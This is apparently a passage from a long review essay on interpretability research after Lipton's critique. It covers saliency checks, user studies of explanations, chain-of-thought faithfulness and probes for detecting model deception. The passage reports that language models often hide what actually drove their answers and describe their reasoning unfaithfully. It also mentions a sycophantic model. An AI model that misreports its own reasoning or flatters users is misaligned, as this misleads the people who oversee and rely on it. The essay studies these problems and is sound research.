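*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. So failing on one dataset doesn't show that a method is useless on all of them. Passing is even weaker evidence that a method works, because a program that turned a network's weights into meaningless static would also pass.

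Researchers still run the test on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The test also contributed to a reaction against saliency maps, and that reaction later shaped mechanistic interpretability. Lipton and Chai go further, claiming that most current saliency maps reveal nothing about the model without further information. This claim is too strong for plain gradients, which at least depend on what the model learned.

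### Lipton's own experiments

Lipton later helped test whether explanations help a learner predict a model's outputs. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network that judged whether film reviews were positive. During training only, some students also received the 10% of words that an explanation method rated most important. Withholding the explanations at test time matters because an explanation can leak the answer, for instance by always highlighting the opening words of positive reviews.

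With 1,000 training reviews, one student agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations, 91.3% with LIME, 92.6% with integrated gradients and 93.9% with attention. Attention, the weights that set how much each word counts in a network, did best overall, but people can train a network so that these weights give a misleading explanation. The methods seldom chose the same words. LIME's words overlapped with those of the other methods by only 11–16%, when choosing at random would give 10%.

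The researchers then tested 30 human students, who saw 40 reviews with explanations and guessed the teacher's output on 20 more without explanations. People who had seen LIME explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 75% for randomly highlighted words. With only ten people per group, the differences were not significant, but nothing suggests that the real explanations helped.

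*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), which Lipton also co-wrote, gave people a better chance to learn. Its 173 participants worked with models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people are right only about 60% of the time. They guessed a model's verdict on a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence, watching the output change as they typed. After every two practice reviews with highlighted words, they did one test review without highlights.

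For one neural network, the researchers also trained a linear model to imitate it on 13,700 extra reviews, and used the imitator's weights as an explanation. One group saw, in addition, a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict. These were the results for the neural network:

| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Verdicts reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
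| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Imitator's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. The word list was the only one that significantly raised the share of test verdicts people managed to reverse. Integrated gradients helped during practice, while people could see the highlights, but not in the test.

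This fits the lecture's argument, since a list of words applies to every review, while highlights on one review don't show what will happen on the next. It is also a reason not to reject post-hoc explanation altogether, because the imitator was fitted after the fact. Rudin, who prefers models that are interpretable by design, might ask why anyone needed the neural network here, since it was right 89.8% of the time and a plain logistic regression was right 87.8% of the time.

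### When the model explains itself

Language models now explain themselves in words, and many write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Davies and Bearman's November 2026 audit, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that no leading developer reports a full set of tests of whether this reasoning is faithful. They report that OpenAI's own tests suggest GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning in its models, though faithfulness is improving in more powerful ones.

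A chain of thought differs from the text explanations Lipton had in mind because it can help produce the answer. A language model produces each word from the text before it, including its own written reasoning. In the game-playing system, a separate program wrote the explanation, so the explanation could not affect the action.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still mislead, and Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen. The answer may already be fixed when the model starts to write, so the reasoning is a justification after the fact even though it appears first. The extra text may give the model room for calculations that the words don't describe. Or the choice of words may carry hidden information. To detect these problems, researchers plant a clue and see whether the reasoning mentions it, damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or reword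 it and see whether performance drops.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Models revealed the hint in only 1–20% of those cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). That paper also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending more on how developers had trained them than on their size. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without added hints, although models trained to reason at length did better.

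Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would answer about a similar patient, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

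(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it scores 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, and their own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues also chose the other inputs well. They used real records that differed from the original in at most two facts, whereas earlier studies had often inserted random words.

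For between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five predicting models predicted incorrectly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

GPT-5.2 is no longer new, and it is unclear how much newer models have improved. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and score among proprietary models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, and larger models were much better at this (the correlation between size and success was 0.87). *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation may also alter the decision being explained.

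Madsen and colleagues suggest why a model's account of itself can be convincing without being faithful. Models learn to explain themselves from the judgements of people who can tell whether an explanation looks good but can't see how the model works. The game-playing system had the same weakness, and Lipton's warning about explanations that please people applies directly to these models.

In one example, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Researchers found this discrepancy by looking inside the network. A test based on prediction could not have exposed it, because the school method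 gives the same answer as Claude for any sum Claude gets right.

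## What did later interpretability and alignment research take from the paper?

Later researchers often reached Lipton's conclusions without citing him, so similar conclusions are weak evidence of influence. Reference lists help distinguish influence from coincidence, although researchers can read a paper without citing it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Eight months after Lipton's workshop paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also complained that researchers agreed little on what interpretability was or how to measure it. They don't cite Lipton, but they trace the demand for interpretability to "incompleteness" in how a problem is specified, which is close to his mismatch thesis. For example, engineers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, whereas they can calculate their uncertainty about a missile's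 position. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanations in well-studied problems such as sorting letters by postcode.

They define interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain something or present it in terms a person can understand. They make the definition precise through tests, which they sort into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real users and real tasks. To test whether explanations help doctors diagnose a disease, for example, researchers give explanations to doctors making diagnoses and check whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations from human experts are an important baseline. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence but requires the most resources.

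Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that people without expertise can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score explanations without human participants, using a formal proxy for quality such as the number of inputs a model uses. This makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something they need.

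The apartment-price experiments were human-grounded, and they show how hard it is to move between levels of evaluation. People who saw the small model's weights were the best at predicting its output but no better than others at using it. A researcher who ran only the prediction test might have concluded that the weights would help someone price a home. Asking people to choose the better explanation is an even weaker test because, as Lipton argued in 2018, they may prefer a wrong one.

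Doshi-Velez and Kim describe what evidence would support a claim of interpretability. Lipton's paper does not do this, though it tells researchers to say which property they mean by the term.

### Lipton's categories on the alignment forums

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lipton's paper reached this field partly through two posts on forums where alignment researchers discuss their work. The first lists questions to ask about a model, and the second adds code and pictures. Both credit Lipton and take their main headings from his paper. For example, simulatability becomes the question of whether a person can walk through the model's steps.

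The posts changed the stated purpose of interpretability more than they changed Lipton's categories. The longer post replaces his five desiderata with trust, safety and contestability. Under safety, it lists models that fail in conditions unlike their training data and models that exploit loopholes in their objectives. This raises new questions, such as which inputs the model gets wrong but a person would not, and whether the model indicates uncertainty when the input is nonsense.

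The intended audience changed too. Both posts report the discouraging apartment experiments, but the shorter one finds them less damning for AI safety because the people using the tools will hopefully be better informed. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues cite research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

The longer post also tests decomposability on handwritten digits. A small decision tree that used readable features, such as the digit's width and number of corners, classified 33% of its training images correctly. A tree of the same depth that used raw pixels got about 50% right, but nobody could explain why it used those particular pixels.

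The nearest-neighbour method is another example that shows a gap in Lipton's scheme. It labels a new case by finding the most similar cases in its training data. One sentence is enough to describe the method, but no person could simulate it when it has to store and search billions of cases.

The posts wrongly describe Lipton's notion of transparency as something people can know before training begins. Nobody can read a linear model's weights until training has produced them. If transparency had to come before training, studying a trained neural network could not provide any.

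### How "mechanistic" acquired four meanings

Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain before starting OpenAI's interpretability team, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes his account of why he wanted a new term. Many of his colleagues deeply distrusted saliency maps, and a senior one told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted sceptics to see that he was instead working out how a network's weights correspond to algorithms. The term first appeared publicly in *Circuits*, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. Olah and colleagues later compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

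The failures of saliency maps are enough to explain this move. The remarks that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote don't mention Lipton, though Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves cite him as one of several earlier writers on the field's muddled vocabulary.

"Mechanistic" soon needed the same treatment. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings, and whether a study counts as mechanistic can depend entirely on which one a speaker has in mind. The examples in this table are invented:

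| Meaning | Academic linguists change a network's internal values and watch its output | The same linguists only look for grammar in those values | A researcher from the newer movement tests inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical: describes the network's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No | Yes |
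| Broad cultural: any interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A standard example of the narrow technical meaning is the induction head, which helps a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". One part of the network finds an earlier "A", and another attends to whatever came after it. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they don't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

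"Mechanistic interpretability" has its cultural meanings because two communities studied language models separately. Academic language researchers had been analysing the insides of networks since about 2016. Members of the newer community often came from outside the field, drawn by arguments that AI threatened human survival, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their methods, while students and funders moved to the new label. Researchers in the newer community have also returned to gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that Olah wanted to get away from. He now calls "mechanistic interpretability" an umbrella term.

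### Circuits, probes and steering

Circuit analysis looks for a small group of components that closely reproduces a network's behaviour on one task. It belongs under transparency because it describes how the model works, and it is closest to decomposability, one of Lipton's three kinds of transparency. But researchers do it after training, which makes it post-hoc in the ordinary sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* anticipates this overlap and says the division "is not absolute" because some post-hoc methods try to find out what a model's parameters mean.

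Lipton's decomposability applies to every part of a model, while a circuit describes how a model does a single task. Deciding what the parts are also takes work, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal values as combinations of a few "features" at a time. Depending on the autoencoder's settings, the same model can yield a few coarse features or many fine ones.

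Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide a network, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one as the only real level. On this view, decomposability depends on the purpose as well as the model, and a division that is useful for controlling a model's outputs may be useless for detecting deception.

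Probing means training a small model to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal values. It fits Lipton's post-hoc category because a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Some early probes seemed to extract more from random values than from trained ones. The mismatch thesis also applies to probes, since they are supervised models whose accuracy is easy to measure but isn't what the researcher wants to know. A better test is to remove the information and see whether the network behaves differently, which brings probing closer to transparency.

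Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019. They still warn researchers to consider what they can legitimately conclude from finding information in a network.

Representation engineering fits Lipton's scheme worst. Researchers look for patterns in a network's internal values that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then monitor those patterns or adjust them to change the output. The monitoring resembles probing, but the adjustment is a form of control, whereas Lipton classified ways of understanding models. People can steer a model without knowing why the adjustment works. Understanding doesn't guarantee good steering either. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which steering with explanations from sparse autoencoders worked less well than simpler methods.

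### Have researchers started defining their terms?

Moshkovitz and colleagues come closest to testing whether the field has changed. They don't cite Lipton, though they ask for much the same things, including claims that an experiment could refute. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, nominally from 2023 and 2024, although their results also cover a 2025 conference. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Averaged across the conferences, the results were:

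| What the papers claimed | Share |
|---|---|
| A new method as the main contribution | 77% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% |
| A formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and their answers matched the model's on 22 of them (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. This matters most for the low figures. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers that had no user study, the reported figure would be about 12% even if no paper had one. User studies are fairly easy to spot, so the error there is probably smaller, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm that.

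The 11% figure for definitions probably makes the field look worse than it is by Lipton's standard. Researchers can say which property they mean without mathematics, as Caruana and colleagues did for their intelligible models. Also, half of the papers claimed to study models interpretable by construction, while the critique by Moshkovitz and colleagues is about post-hoc methods.

However, the 56% may make the field look better than it is. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that researchers test faithfulness in several ways, such as randomising the model's weights, altering the input, or retraining the model. These tests measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another. Researchers who claim that a method is faithful therefore need to specify what they mean, as Lipton argued they should when they claim that a model is interpretable.

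Lipton didn't count papers in 2016, so nobody can tell from these figures how much practice has changed since then. Within the survey, the share of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from one year to the next at all three conferences, while user studies stayed at around one paper in ten. At the 2025 computer vision and language processing meetings, about a fifth of the relevant papers had user studies.

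Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, most of whom worked at universities. Twenty wanted explanations to increase trust, the first of Lipton's desiderata. Only ten had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, while eighteen said it was easy to use or well documented. Fifteen didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Five hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct but believed them because they were what they expected. This is risky because an explanation is most useful when it reveals something unexpected, as the asthma rule did.

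Even so, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. But a tool can help people find bugs even when nobody has defined what it measures, and Lipton's demand for definitions applies more strongly to published claims than to private debugging.

### Define it, replace it or defend it

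Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put foundations ahead of new methods. Their checklist covers whether a paper defines its aim, makes falsifiable claims, tests faithfulness, names a real use, and tries the method with its intended users. They also propose checking automated scores against people's performance on a particular task. This proposal develops the rule Doshi-Velez and Kim set for functionally-grounded evaluation in 2017. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite that paper, so this influence is documented.

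One objection is that good definitions might emerge from trial and error, as theory followed practice in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had accuracy scores as a clear measure of progress, and explanation has nothing comparable. This is a good reply, and the lack of such a measure also makes the problem hard. If Lipton's mismatch thesis is right, any score for explanation will have to differ from task to task.

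Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose largely abandoning post-hoc explanations for users. They want qualified experts to test and certify a system's outputs, so that people can rely on it as patients rely on a prescription without knowing how the drug works. Developers would still analyse models to find faults. Afroogh and colleagues cite Lipton among critics of explainable AI who "view it as myth", but this is a loose reading, because he objected to undefined claims and defended some uses of post-hoc explanation.

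Their most ambitious argument is a dilemma about explaining one model with a simpler one, and it fails on both sides. They argue that if the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was never a black box and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, a third model has to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on for ever. But a complete match would show that the explanation had succeeded, not that the original needed none, just as a good English translation doesn't show that the original was in English. An incomplete match doesn't need another model to explain it, because people can read a short linear model directly and measure how often it agrees with the original.

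The practical case is stronger. Afroogh and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on an AI system simply because it gave an explanation. Expert checking could avoid that, though they admit it could create bottlenecks and give professional gatekeepers too much power. It works best where experts can recognise a right answer, and is less useful to a rejected loan applicant who wants to contest the decision.

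In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Potts defends the field, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them. This is only partly true because, as Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Potts also lists improvements that came from studying models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another kind of language model. These are good examples, but he also counts informal analysis and intuition as interpretability "work". If any careful study of a model qualifies, the claim that interpretability helps can hardly be false. Potts doesn't mention Lipton, but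 Lipton complained about this kind of claim.

Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that he had no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for later, when those tests start to fail.

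These proposals conflict less than their titles suggest, and they disagree mainly about explanations for people other than researchers and developers. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding, Afroogh and colleagues would keep such analysis for developers, and Potts mostly defends the same work.

### Checking a model for deception

Lipton's rule is just as useful to a safety team. If a laboratory announces that it examined a new model's internals and found no sign of deception, the first question is what it looked for. Williams and colleagues note that researchers still have to settle what deception is and whether models have the mental states it requires. The laboratory could avoid some of these questions by naming a narrower target, such as a response from a probe that activates when the model states something it has elsewhere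 identified as false.

It would then have to state what the probe is for, because the same error rates can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies but also flags 1% of honest ones, then in 100,000 replies it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Only about 9% of its alarms would be right. The probe might still be excellent for choosing which replies a person should read, but its alarms would be a poor reason to shut the model down.

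The evidence also has to match the claim. If the laboratory measured the 95% on lies it had instructed the model to tell, the probe might miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. If the laboratory says it has found the cause of the deception, it should change the internal values it identified and show that the model then deceives less.
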